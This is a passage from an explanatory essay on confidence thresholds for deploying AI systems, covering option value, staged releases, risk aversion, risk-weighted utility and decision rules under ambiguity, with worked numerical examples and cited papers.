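The hospital could not look up the answer instead, because Mikkelsen found no trial of the correction on any of 55 published systems. The screening also has to use enough documents. Its specificity, the share of unsuitable cases it correctly rejected, rose from 33% with 10 documents to 97% with 75.

### Waiting when deployment cannot be undone

Sometimes a developer can learn more by waiting, for example because other people are studying similar systems. If the developer cannot reverse a deployment, deploying now means giving up the chance to use what it would have learned. Economists call the value of keeping that chance "option value", and the formula t = R/(1 + R) leaves it out.

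Suppose a system could be used for two years. Each year of use gains the developer 1 if the system is safe and loses 19 if it is unsafe, so R is 19. After one year, everyone will find out whether it is safe, even if nobody has deployed it. A developer who is 96% confident and deploys irreversibly now gains 0.96 × 2 − 0.04 × 38 = 0.40 on average. This is better than never deploying, as the 95% threshold implies. But a developer who waits a year and deploys only if the system is safe gains 0.96 on average, more than twice as much.

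Deploying immediately is better than waiting only if the developer is at least 97.4% confident. If the developer could withdraw the system after a year, the threshold would fall back to 95%, because deploying now would put only the first year at risk.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to the whole economy. In its model, a new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some industries that adopt it will be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the industries where it could do the least damage. This holds even for a risk-neutral planner, who cares only about average outcomes.

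In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the chance that a disaster will ever occur starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the industries using the technology cannot switch back afterwards. Full adoption then takes about 40 years. If the new technology makes the economy grow faster, at 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption takes almost 60 years. They give two reasons for the longer wait. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and faster growth makes the distant future matter more, so a few years of delay lose relatively little.

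The timetable is long because people learn slowly. With the figures above, 20 years without a disaster reduce the chance of one from 20% to about 8%, and 40 years reduce it to about 3%. If disasters took two years on average to appear instead of 20, four years without one would reduce the chance to about 3%. Few AI models stay in use for even four years, so the example applies more to adopting AI in general than to releasing a particular model.

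### When only deployment reveals the harm

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) points out that Acemoglu and Lensman assume people learn about harms at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. If harms come to light only through use, people lose time by waiting and learn nothing about the harms.

In the two-year example, suppose that nobody can tell whether the system is safe until it has been in use for a year. If the developer can then withdraw it, a safe system gains 2 in total and an unsafe one loses only 19. The cost ratio falls to 9.5 and the threshold to 90.5%. The same system can therefore have any of three thresholds:

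| | Everyone learns after a year anyway | Only deployment reveals the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Deployment can be reversed** | 95% | 90.5% |
| **Deployment cannot be reversed** | 97.4% | 95% |

The bottom right figure assumes that the developer must deploy to everyone or no one. Gans also considers partial adoption, where the chance of detecting harm in the first period equals the share of users who have the system. Under this model, if the developer in the example is 96% confident and can't withdraw the system from its first users, it should start with about 63% of users and expand to everyone if no harm is detected. This gains 0.50 on average, compared with 0.40 for deploying to everyone at once.

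A developer who is only 94.5% confident should start with about 45% of users. This gains 0.11 on average, whereas deploying to everyone would lose 0.20. Being able to learn from use therefore makes an optimistic developer more cautious and a slightly pessimistic one more willing to deploy.

The right assumption depends on the harm. Gans thinks testing beforehand works well for products such as drugs, which behave much the same in a trial as in ordinary use. It works less well when people change their behavior in response to the technology. In schools, for example, generative AI might demotivate students at first by making their work harder to assess, but help them later through personalized teaching. A short trial would detect the early harm but miss the later benefit.

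Some harms appear only after both wide use and time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, therefore model learning from both, with a regulator who does not know what the developer knows or how much it cares about harm to others. They recommend that the regulator limit how widely the developer may deploy the technology at each date, and adjust the limit as evidence comes in. The developer may go more slowly if it has private reasons for caution.

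Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy guarantees a better worst-case outcome than the speed limit, and that it is the only policy with this guarantee that always remains worth keeping as events unfold. The regulator still has to choose the limit by working out how fast it would deploy the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. That requires estimating the harm, the benefit and the rate of learning, which remains the hardest part of the job.

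### Waiting in a dangerous world

Delay can also endanger people if the system would have protected them from something else. In 2021, Binder proposed a rule for the extreme case of a superintelligent system, where launching a safe system would end other threats to humanity, such as engineered pandemics, and launching an unsafe one would cause extinction. Waiting gives researchers time to make the launch safer, but each year carries some background hazard, the chance that another threat destroys humanity first.

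Suppose a launch today would be safe with probability q, and a launch next year with probability q′. If m is the background hazard for one year, waiting a year succeeds with probability (1 − m)q′. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as the proportional rise in the chance of a safe launch exceeds the background hazard.

Suppose the launch risk is 5% and falls by a tenth each year, while the background hazard is 0.1% a year. Waiting a year reduces the launch risk to 4.5%, which raises the chance of a safe launch from 95% to 95.5%. That gain is about five times the hazard, so waiting is better. It remains better for about 16 years, until the launch risk has fallen to about 1%. Another year's wait would then add slightly less than 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a safe launch, too little to offset the hazard.

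The confidence threshold here is about 99%, and it depends on the two rates of change rather than a cost ratio. If the background hazard were 1% a year, the threshold would fall to about 91%, and a system with a 5% launch risk would meet it immediately.

A government that fears for its own survival may face a higher hazard while it waits than humanity as a whole does. It might then launch an AI system at a 9% risk when everyone else would be better off waiting until the risk fell to 1%. A new safety technique could then do harm. If the technique reduced the launch risk from 12% to 8%, the government would launch at once, when it would otherwise have waited at least for a while.

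Binder's rule assumes that the launch risk keeps falling. If safety research stalls, waiting adds hazard without making the launch safer. The rule also leaves out the benefits of an earlier launch other than protection. A later section covers how these benefits affect the best delay.

### Releasing a system in stages

A developer can combine testing with deployment by releasing a system to a small group first. Having fewer users may leave R unchanged, as explained earlier, but the threshold for this first stage is still lower because the developer can stop if something goes wrong.

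Suppose a full release gains 1 if the system is safe and loses 19 if it is unsafe. The first stage accounts for 1% of total use, and during it the developer detects and withdraws 90% of unsafe systems and no safe ones. An unsafe system then causes a loss of 0.19 in the first stage and has a 10% chance of causing the other 18.81 later. Its expected loss is about 2.07, so the developer should begin the first stage if it is at least about 67% confident that the system is safe.

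Expanding to everyone still requires 95% confidence, since the cost ratio for the remaining users is still 19. But a first stage without problems raises the developer's confidence from 67% to about 95%.

These figures depend heavily on what share of unsafe systems the first stage detects. If it detects only 30%, the threshold for starting rises to 93%, close to the 95% needed for an immediate full release. Rare harms are especially likely to go unnoticed in a small group.

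Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, ask how large the first group of users should be. A larger group makes the developer more likely to learn something, but exposes more people to harm. If the chance of learning grows with the square root of the number of users, doubling the harm each user causes reduces the best group size to a quarter. A developer that ignores most of the harm to others will therefore test on too many people. It will also release some systems it should have withdrawn.

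Taxing the developer for any damage would not fully correct this, because an optimistic developer expects to pay little tax. Guerreiro and colleagues instead propose that the regulator decide which systems need a trial, then use the results to decide whether to allow a full release. They ignore the fixed costs of running a trial, so in their model every system that is too risky to release immediately gets at least a small trial. They note that with fixed costs, some systems would be neither released nor tested. The same happens below Pauker and Kassirer's lower threshold.

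The first stage can also make the next one safer. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. According to *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026), the model had already found thousands of serious security flaws, so the company wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. Fixing such flaws reduces the harm a general release would do, which lowers the confidence needed for one, even if nobody learns anything new about the model.

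OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 Sol shows the appeal and limits of a staged release. On June 26, 2026, the company made the model available to about 20 partners approved by the US government, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*. OpenAI said that the government had asked for the limited preview and that testing would continue during it. *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a post on the company's community forum, gave July 9 as the date of the wider release, 13 days later.

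Trusted partners are unlikely to misuse a model, which reduces the harm in the first stage but also means that the preview reveals little about what malicious users would do with it. With only twenty partners, a problem that affects one organization in 100 would have about an 18% chance of appearing.

OpenAI objected to making such previews the norm, arguing that the process "keeps the best tools from users". If people would otherwise have used the model for three years, a 13-day delay loses about 1% of its benefits, and even a weak test may justify that delay. If a newer model replaces it after eight weeks, the same delay takes up almost a quarter of its useful life.

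## How risk aversion moves the threshold

Every threshold so far assumes a risk-neutral decision-maker, who values a gamble at its average outcome. But *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) cites laboratory experiments and studies of economic behavior in which most people were at least somewhat risk-averse, accepting a lower average gain in return for a more certain one. Risk aversion can either raise or lower the confidence needed to deploy an AI system.

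### Two meanings of "risk-averse"

A developer who demands 99% confidence before deploying an AI system may think that wrongly deploying it is 99 times as bad as wrongly withholding it, which a risk-neutral person can also believe. Or the developer may think the two errors are closer to equally bad but dislike gambling. People might call the developer risk-averse in either case, but economists use the term only for the dislike of gambling.

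Papers about AI often describe the cost ratio in terms of risk. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur calls a cost ratio of 100 a "risk tolerance", although the calculation compares only expected costs. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on AI assistants that offer help without being asked, has "risk-sensitive" in its title. But it derives its rule for when to offer help by minimizing the expected cost of unwanted offers and missed chances to help, as a risk-neutral person would.

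Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate the economist's sense of risk aversion with two people choosing a restaurant. Nate and Kate both value dinner at a fashionable new place more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. They agree that they have a 50% chance of getting into the new place and are certain of a table at the other. Nate tries the new place and Kate plays safe. Since they have the same values and beliefs, their choices differ because of their attitudes to risk.

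A confidence cutoff alone does not show whether it comes from unequal costs or from risk aversion. A risk-neutral person who requires 75% confidence must think a wrong deployment is three times as costly as a wrong withholding. A risk-averse person can have the same cutoff when the two errors cost the same amount of money. Anyone who used the formula R = t/(1 − t) to infer a cost ratio from their past decisions would get 3 for both people.

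### When withholding is the sure option

Economists usually model risk aversion with a concave utility function, in which each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, so losing $50,000 lowers utility more than gaining $50,000 raises it.

Suppose a trader with $100,000 is considering an AI trading agent. If the trader deploys it, they gain $50,000 if it is safe and lose $50,000 if it is unsafe. If they withhold it, they keep their $100,000 for certain. The two errors cost the same, so R is 1 and a risk-neutral trader needs 50% confidence to deploy.

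The formula t = H/(H + B) still works for a risk-averse trader, provided that H and B are differences in utility instead of dollars. With u for utility and wealth in thousands of dollars, the threshold is

t = (u(100) − u(50))/(u(150) − u(50)).

A common choice for u is the logarithm of wealth, which makes every doubling of wealth equally valuable. The threshold is then ln 2/ln 3, or 63%. Other choices differ in their relative risk aversion, a number that measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as wealth grows. It is 0 for a risk-neutral person and 1 for someone with log utility.

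| Relative risk aversion | Value of an extra dollar after wealth doubles | Sure amount worth as much as a coin flip between $50,000 and $150,000 | Confidence threshold | Cost ratio a risk-neutral person would need for that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | $100,000 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 (log utility) | 1/2 | $86,600 | 63% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $75,000 | 75% | 3 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $67,100 | 84% | 5.4 |

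Risk aversion also raises the threshold when the errors have unequal costs. If the agent would gain only $10,000 when safe, R is 5 and the risk-neutral threshold is 83%. It rises to 88% with log utility and 92% with a relative risk aversion of 2.

The effect depends on how large the stakes are compared with the trader's wealth:

| Amount the trader could gain or lose | Log utility | Relative risk aversion of 2 | Relative risk aversion of 3 |
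|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 51.3% | 52.5% | 53.7% |
| $50,000 | 63.1% | 75.0% | 84.4% |
| $90,000 | 78.2% | 95.0% | 99.3% |

Risking 5% of the trader's wealth barely moves the threshold from 50%, but risking 90% can require near certainty. Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, accepts that concave utility probably explains much of people's caution about large financial risks. Concave utility also gives a large company reason to deploy a system that a small one should withhold, even if they agree about the evidence and would gain or lose the same amounts of money.

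Changing the stakes therefore helps to show why someone has a high cutoff. If the possible gain and loss both shrink to a tenth of their original size, a risk-neutral person with a cost ratio of 3 still requires 75% confidence, but a trader who required 75% because of a relative risk aversion of 2 requires only 52.5%.

### When deployment works like insurance

Deployment can also be the safer choice. Suppose a shop owner with $100,000 might suffer a cyberattack that would cost $50,000. An AI security system would prevent the loss, but it costs $20,000 whether or not the attack comes. The owner is sure the system works but not whether the attack will come. Deploying the system leaves the owner with $80,000 either way, while withholding it leaves $100,000 if there is no attack and $50,000 if there is one.

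A wrong deployment here means paying $20,000 to prevent an attack that was never going to happen. A wrong withholding means losing $50,000 to save $20,000, a net cost of $30,000. R is therefore 2/3, and a risk-neutral owner should deploy the system if the probability of an attack is at least 40%. For a risk-averse owner, the threshold is

t = (u(100) − u(80))/(u(100) − u(50)),

which is 32% with log utility, 25% with a relative risk aversion of 2, and 19% with a relative risk aversion of 3. Risk aversion makes the owner more willing to deploy.

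The thresholds move in opposite directions because, under concave utility, each dollar matters more when people have less money. An unsafe trading agent takes the trader from $100,000 down to $50,000, and each dollar in that range matters more than each dollar between $100,000 and $150,000. The security system costs the owner money when no attack comes and they are relatively rich, but saves them money when an attack would otherwise leave them with $50,000.

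This reasoning becomes less reliable if the security system might fail. Suppose it has a 20% chance of not stopping an attack. An owner who deploys it could pay the $20,000, lose another $50,000 to the attack and end up with $30,000, which is worse than any outcome without the system.

| Relative risk aversion | Probability of attack needed if the system always works | Probability needed if it fails to stop one attack in five |
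|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 50% |
| 1 (log utility) | 32% | 45% |
| 2 | 25% | 43% |
| 3 | 19% | 52% |
| 4 | 14% | Never deploy |

With the unreliable system, moderate risk aversion still lowers the threshold, but strong risk aversion raises it. An owner with a relative risk aversion of 4 would refuse the system even if an attack were certain. Deploying it would then leave the owner with $70,000 on average, compared with $50,000 without it, but the owner cares most about avoiding the one-in-five chance of being left with $30,000.

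### Diagnostic and therapeutic risk

The economist Louis Eeckhoudt found the same reversal in medicine when he compared two kinds of uncertainty, as Sevim and Felder (2022) explain in *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion*. Under diagnostic risk, the doctor does not know whether the patient is ill, but the treatment works if they are. Under therapeutic risk, the patient is certainly ill, but the treatment may fail and leave them worse off. Risk aversion makes treatment more attractive under diagnostic risk and less attractive under therapeutic risk.

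Bleichrodt, Crainich and colleagues prove the result for diagnostic risk in *Risk aversion and the value of diagnostic tests*. Treatment helps a sick patient and does some harm to a healthy one, so it narrows the gap in health between the two possible outcomes. More risk-averse patients value this more, so they should accept treatment at a lower probability of disease.

Suppose a healthy patient scores 100 on a health scale and a sick one scores 40. Treatment raises the sick patient to 60, and its side effects lower the healthy one to 90, so the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 30. A risk-neutral patient should accept treatment if the probability of disease is at least 10/(10 + 20), or 33%. For a risk-averse patient with log utility, the threshold is 21%.

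Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. In a laboratory experiment described in *Patient Preferences and Treatment Thresholds under Diagnostic Risk*, risk aversion lowered the average probability of illness at which participants chose treatment.

In general, a risk-averse person prefers whichever action narrows the spread of outcomes. The trading agent resembles a treatment that may fail, because the trader would be fine without it. The security system resembles a treatment for a disease the patient may not have. Someone considering an AI system can therefore ask whether the main uncertainty is about the system or about the problem it is meant to solve. Sevim and Felder report that ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the probabilities, strengthens the effect in both cases. The next section discusses ambiguity aversion.

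Risk aversion can also raise or lower the value of a test. Bleichrodt and colleagues show this for tests whose only purpose is to improve the decision. If a disease is rare, patients would go untreated without the test. Testing gets the sick ones treated, which improves the worst outcome, so risk-averse patients value the test more. If the disease is common, everyone would be treated without the test, and testing only spares healthy patients the side effects. This improves the best outcome and widens the spread of outcomes, so risk-averse patients value the test less.

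The pattern reverses for the trading agent. Suppose a perfect test could reveal whether the agent is safe. Without the test, a trader who is 90% confident that it is safe would deploy it and risk losing $50,000. The test removes that risk, so a risk-neutral trader should pay up to $5,000 for it and one with log utility up to about $9,600. A trader who is 40% confident would keep a sure $100,000 without the test, so the test offers a chance of gaining more. In that case, the risk-neutral trader should pay up to $20,000 and the one with log utility only up to about $17,200.

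### Cutoffs for systems that make many decisions

An AI system that sorts cases, such as one that flags suspicious transactions, has a cutoff of its own. In *Cutoff Threshold Decisions for Classification Algorithms with Risk Aversion* (*Decision Analysis*, 2022), Hupman derived the best cutoffs for risk-neutral and risk-averse users. Which cutoff was higher depended on the application. The risk-averse cutoff was sensitive to the share of positive cases in the data and the ratio of the costs of the two kinds of error.

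Hupman also found that multiplying both costs by the same factor did not change the best risk-averse cutoff. The trader's threshold, by contrast, rises steeply as the stakes approach the trader's whole wealth. A company should therefore be careful about applying Hupman's result to a single decision that could bankrupt it. In Hupman's study, using the wrong attitude to risk did more damage when the system wrongly flagged more of the negative cases.

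Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021), in *Algorithmic Insurance*, study companies that may have to pay for an AI system's mistakes. They measure risk by conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. A company that looks at a narrower range of worst cases is more risk-averse. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki prove that the best cutoff still has the form R/(1 + R), but R now comes from the costs in those worst cases.

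They give the example of a hospital that might face normal conditions, a shortage of supplies or an epidemic. Suppose the hospital treats patients whenever an AI system's estimated probability of infection exceeds a cutoff, which it has to fix in advance. In a typical ten months, the conditions and costs are:

| Conditions | Months | Cost of treating a healthy patient | Cost of missing an infected one |
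|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7 | 1 | 19 |
| Shortage | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Epidemic | 1 | 20 | 180 |

A risk-neutral hospital adds up the costs over all ten months. They come to 67 for needless treatment and 353 for missed infections, so the cutoff is 67/(67 + 353), or 16%. If the hospital considers only the worst three months, the shortages count for more and the cutoff rises to 60/(60 + 220), or 21%. If it considers only the worst month, when the epidemic occurs, the cutoff falls to 10%. As the hospital becomes more risk-averse, it therefore treats fewer people at first and then more.

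If conditions differ only in their stakes, with the same cost ratio in each, risk aversion does not affect the cutoff, because the model averages over patients within each month and the hospital is uncertain only about which conditions it will face. A system that makes thousands of separate small decisions is much closer to this model than the trader's single large bet is.

In a case study of AI systems that read mammograms, Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki found that choosing the cutoff for accuracy made losses in the worst cases 77% higher than the best cutoff did in routine screening, and 297% higher when doctors were investigating a suspected cancer. But accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, while a missed cancer that leads to a lawsuit costs nearly $1 million on average, compared with about $1,200 in follow-up care for a false alarm. Much of the best cutoff's advantage could therefore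 come from using a realistic cost ratio, which a risk-neutral company would do too.

### Weighting probabilities instead of outcomes

Concave utility explains caution by assigning less value to each additional gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes two coffee drinkers who would both rather have one cup for certain than a coin flip between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy a second cup as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting at least one. Concave utility describes the first drinker well but misrepresents how much the second drinker likes coffee.

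The difference matters when the outcomes are lives. In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson considers a donor who can either cure one person of blindness for certain or take a 1% chance of curing 101 people. Curing the hundredth person seems just as valuable as curing the first, but a donor who believes that can still prefer to cure one person for certain.

Concave utility is also a poor explanation for caution about small sums. Suppose someone would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich they were. Rabin proved that if concave utility is the reason, they would also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount.

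The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed an alternative to expected utility called risk-weighted expected utility, which she explains in *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017). The calculation starts with the utility of the worst possible outcome, which is guaranteed. It then adds the increase in utility from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. If the weight equals the probability, the result is ordinary expected utility. A risk-averse person gives improvements less weight than their probability, for example by squaring it, so an improvement with a 50% chance gets a weight of 25%.

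Suppose the trader values every dollar equally but squares probabilities in this way. Deploying the agent leaves the trader with at least $50,000 and a probability p of having $100,000 more. In thousands of dollars, deploying is worth 50 + 100p² and withholding is worth 100. Deploying is worth at least as much when p² is at least 1/2, so the trader needs about 71% confidence.

The same calculation works for any pair of costs, as long as withholding has a certain outcome. Deploying loses H at worst and has probability p of being better than that by B + H. It is therefore worthwhile when

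p²(B + H) ≥ H,

or p² ≥ t, where t is the risk-neutral threshold. The new threshold is the square root of t.

| Cost ratio (R) | Risk-neutral threshold | Threshold with squared probabilities | Cost ratio a risk-neutral person would need for that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 71% | 2.4 |
| 9 | 90% | 95% | 18 |
| 99 | 99% | 99.5% | about 200 |
| 999 | 99.9% | 99.95% | about 2,000 |

Squaring the probability of success gives the chance of succeeding twice in a row. A person who squares it therefore values a gamble as if they had to take it twice and keep the worse result. When the risk is small, taking the gamble twice almost exactly doubles it. The highest chance of the system being unsafe that the person will accept is therefore about half the usual level, as it would be for a risk-neutral person if R doubled.

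Unlike thresholds based on concave utility, these stay the same when both stakes shrink to a tenth of their size. But squaring probabilities also makes people more willing to buy protection. The shop owner would deploy the reliable security system if an attack were at least 23% likely, down from 40%.

### The case for risk-weighting

The best-known argument for Buchak's theory comes from a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

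Expected utility theory cannot explain both preferences. If the utility u of having nothing is 0, preferring the 10% chance of $5 million means that 0.10 × u($5 million) > 0.11 × u($1 million). Preferring the sure million means that u($1 million) > 0.89 × u($1 million) + 0.10 × u($5 million). Subtracting 0.89 × u($1 million) from both sides gives 0.11 × u($1 million) > 0.10 × u($5 million), which contradicts the first inequality.

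Risk-weighting removes the contradiction. Suppose $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2, and the person squares probabilities. The 10% chance of $5 million is then worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02, more than the 11% chance of $1 million, which is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.012. The gamble with a 1% chance of nothing is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.990, slightly less than the sure million, which is worth 1.

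Buchak argues that people with such preferences are reasoning consistently about how to get what they want. Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that, on this argument, improving any possible outcome should always count in a gamble's favor, but not necessarily in proportion to that outcome's probability. Two people with the same goals can reasonably disagree about how much a good chance of success makes up for a small chance of disaster.

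Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, replies that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. A common way to accommodate Allais's choices is to describe the outcomes more fully. Someone who turns down a sure million, gambles, and gets nothing also feels regret, so their outcome is worse than simply having nothing. But if people can redescribe outcomes freely, they can make almost any set of choices look rational, and the theory no longer guides anyone's choices.

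Buchak's theory permits very cautious attitudes, and Easwaran extends it to people who give infinitely more weight to the worst outcome than to any other. A trader with this attitude would withhold the trading agent unless certain it was safe. The shop owner, with the same attitude, would deploy the reliable security system if there was any chance of an attack.

*Friend or Foe* (2025) considers intermediate levels of caution in a related problem, where a hospital must decide how much to rely on an AI system that may not share its goals. As the hospital gives more weight to the worst case, its best policy moves gradually from trusting the system for every group of patients, through various hedges, to ignoring it completely. Ignoring the system is the safe option here, so caution again favors withholding.

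### Does risk aversion survive many decisions?

The main objection to risk-weighting is that people face many gambles over their lives, and the risks tend to average out. The philosopher Johanna Thoma develops this objection in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, starting from a story from the economist Paul Samuelson. A colleague of Samuelson's refused an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. The hundred bets gain $5,000 on average and have less than a 0.5% chance of losing money overall.

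Buchak's theory seems to justify the colleague in refusing one bet but accepting a hundred. For someone who squares probabilities and values every dollar equally, one bet is worth −$25 and a hundred together are worth about $4,005. But if the colleague expects to face many similar bets, he should accept each one as part of a plan to accept them all. Three bets are enough to make the plan worthwhile. Thoma concludes that someone who takes future choices into account and sticks to their plans will make nearly the same decisions as a risk-neutral person. If people can instead consider each bet separately whenever they like, the right choice under the theory depends on how they happen to group their decisions.

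The objection applies to developers who release many systems. Suppose a company has eight systems, is 60% confident in each, and would gain or lose 50 on each, as with the trading agent. If it squares probabilities, it needs 71% confidence to deploy a single system, so it would reject each one considered alone. But if the systems' failures are independent, deploying all eight is better by the same rule than deploying none.

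Wilkinson answers that there are important exceptions, even for people who stick to their plans. A decision with unusually high stakes may be too large for the others to balance out, and someone near the end of their life may have too few decisions left to balance out the risks. When two options have the same average outcome, a risk-averse person may prefer the safer one however often they face the choice. Some kinds of risk aversion also affect decisions no matter how many times they are repeated.

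AI systems may be another exception because their failures are often related. Suppose the company's eight systems are all built on the same model and share any hidden flaw, so they are either all safe or all unsafe. Deploying all eight is then a single gamble with eight times the stakes, and the company still needs 71% confidence.

Risk-weighting can also make a free test unattractive, whereas a risk-neutral developer never loses by running one, since it can ignore the result. Suppose the trader squares probabilities and is 90% confident that the agent is safe. A free but weak test fails 2% of safe agents and 8% of unsafe ones. If the agent failed, the trader's confidence would drop to 69%, just below the 71% threshold, and the trader would withhold it.

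Before running the test, however, the trader values deploying without it at 50 + 100 × 0.9² = 131. Testing first, and deploying only if the agent passes, is worth about 130. The trader should therefore refuse the free test, because a failure would lead them to withhold the agent. Defenders of risk-weighting can reply that the trader should run the test and deploy as planned even if the agent fails, but the trader would then have to ignore the threshold that the theory recommends after a failed test.

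## Deciding when the probability of safety is itself unknown

Every threshold so far relies on a single probability that the system is safe, but sometimes the evidence supports only a range, such as 92% to 99%. Economists call this ambiguity, and use "risk" for cases where people know the probabilities. Drawing a ball from an urn of 100 involves risk if people know that 95 are white, and ambiguity if they know only that between 92 and 99 are.

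The probability of safety may be known only as a range, however much data people collect. Suppose a regulator has records of 1,000 AI agents similar to the one under review. Of these, 920 proved safe, 10 proved unsafe, and companies withdrew the other 70 before anyone could tell. The share of safe agents is 92% if all 70 were unsafe and 99% if all 70 were safe. Records of another 1,000 agents would not narrow this range if the same proportion of outcomes were missing.

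Researchers often assume that the missing cases resemble the known ones, which here would give 920/930, or about 99%. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that this assumption is rarely credible outside ideal randomized experiments. It would be doubtful here too, since companies may have withdrawn the agents because they suspected a problem.

### Two rules for a range

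Suppose the probability of safety, p, lies somewhere between a and b. As before, B is the gain from deploying a safe system and H is the loss from deploying an unsafe one. Compared with withholding, deploying yields on average

pB − (1 − p)H = (B + H)(p − t),

where t is the usual confidence threshold.

One rule is to judge each action by its worst expected result. Withholding yields 0 whatever p is, and the expected result of deploying is lowest when p equals a. Under this rule, the decision-maker should deploy only if a is at least t.

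Another rule, minimax regret, is to choose the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. Deploying is the mistake if p is below t, with a regret of at most (B + H)(t − a), and withholding is the mistake if p is above t, with a regret of at most (B + H)(b − t). The rule therefore permits deploying when t − a ≤ b − t, that is, when the midpoint of a and b is at least t.

The rules disagree when R is 19 and the range is 92% to 99%. The low end is below the 95% threshold, so the worst-case rule withholds the system. The midpoint is 95.5%, so the minimax-regret rule deploys it. The table gives the regrets for this range and three others, with the cost of one wrong withholding as the unit:

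| Range for the chance that the system is safe | Largest regret from deploying | Largest regret from withholding | Worst-case rule | Minimax-regret rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% to 99% | 0 | 0.8 | Deploy | Deploy |
| 92% to 99% | 0.6 | 0.8 | Withhold | Deploy |
| 90% to 99% | 1.0 | 0.8 | Withhold | Withhold |
| 85% to 94% | 2.0 | 0 | Withhold | Withhold |

The midpoint rule measures regret against someone who knows p but not whether this particular system is safe. Earlier sections measured regret against someone who knows whether the system is safe. On that stricter comparison, the largest expected regret is (1 − a)H for deploying and bB for withholding, so deploying requires b/(1 − a) to be at least R. For the range of 92% to 99%, b/(1 − a) is about 12, which is less than R, so the decision-maker should withhold. A developer who claims to minimize regret therefore has to specify which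 comparison they are using.

Regret in both versions is a calculated loss. *Regret-sensitive treatment decisions* (Fujii and Osaki, 2018) instead studies regret as an emotion that people want to avoid. This emotion does not change the ordinary threshold if it is proportional to the loss.

### Deploying to some of the users

Under minimax regret, a developer that has the option of deploying to only some users should do so whenever the range includes the threshold. Manski derives the best split of patients between two medical treatments with uncertain benefits. Applied to deployment, his formula sets the share of users who should get the system at (b − t)/(b − a), the fraction of the range above the threshold.

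For the range of 92% to 99%, this share is 4/7, or about 57%. The largest possible regret is then about 0.34, compared with 0.6 for deploying to everyone. Under the worst-case rule, the best choice is still to deploy to no one.

In the earlier examples of partial release, the developer wanted to learn from the first users. Here a partial release makes sense even if the developer learns nothing, because it limits the loss from either mistake. But this is true only if the harm grows in proportion to the number of users. If a single copy of an unsafe system could cause the whole disaster, limiting the release to 57% of users would prevent little harm.

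A developer who must deploy to everyone or no one could achieve the same expected regret by deploying with 57% probability. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, reviews several results that recommend randomizing this way, but finds it hard to imagine a policymaker doing so for a whole population.

### The cost ratio behind a significance level

Regulators often use a statistical test instead of stating a range or a cost ratio. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, a drug regulator approves a new drug only if a drug no better than the existing treatment would do at least as well in the trial at most 5% of the time. An AI regulator could use the same test to compare a new system's accident rate with the current system's.

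The 5% level is a convention. Manski notes that medical trials usually allow a 5% chance of wrongly approving a treatment and a 10–20% chance of wrongly rejecting one, and that the theory of hypothesis testing doesn't justify these figures. Still, choosing any level implies a view about how much worse one error is than the other.

*Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (Tetenov, 2017) starts with the simplest case, where every wrong approval costs K and every wrong rejection costs 1. A 5% test approves a very slightly harmful product almost 5% of the time, for an expected cost of 0.05K. It rejects a very slightly beneficial product almost 95% of the time, for an expected cost of 0.95. The test level that minimizes the larger of these expected costs makes them equal, so a 5% test is best when K is 0.95/0.05, or 19, and a 1% test is best when K is 99.

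The arithmetic is the same as for the confidence threshold, but the 5% is a false positive rate, not the chance that an approved product is harmful.

Tetenov objects that this calculation treats large and small errors alike. Its worst cases are products with almost no effect, where a mistake hardly matters. In *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria* (2012), Tetenov instead lets the loss grow with the size of the effect. The regret of a test is then the probability of an error multiplied by the harm or benefit at stake, and the regulator weights regret from wrong approvals K times as heavily.

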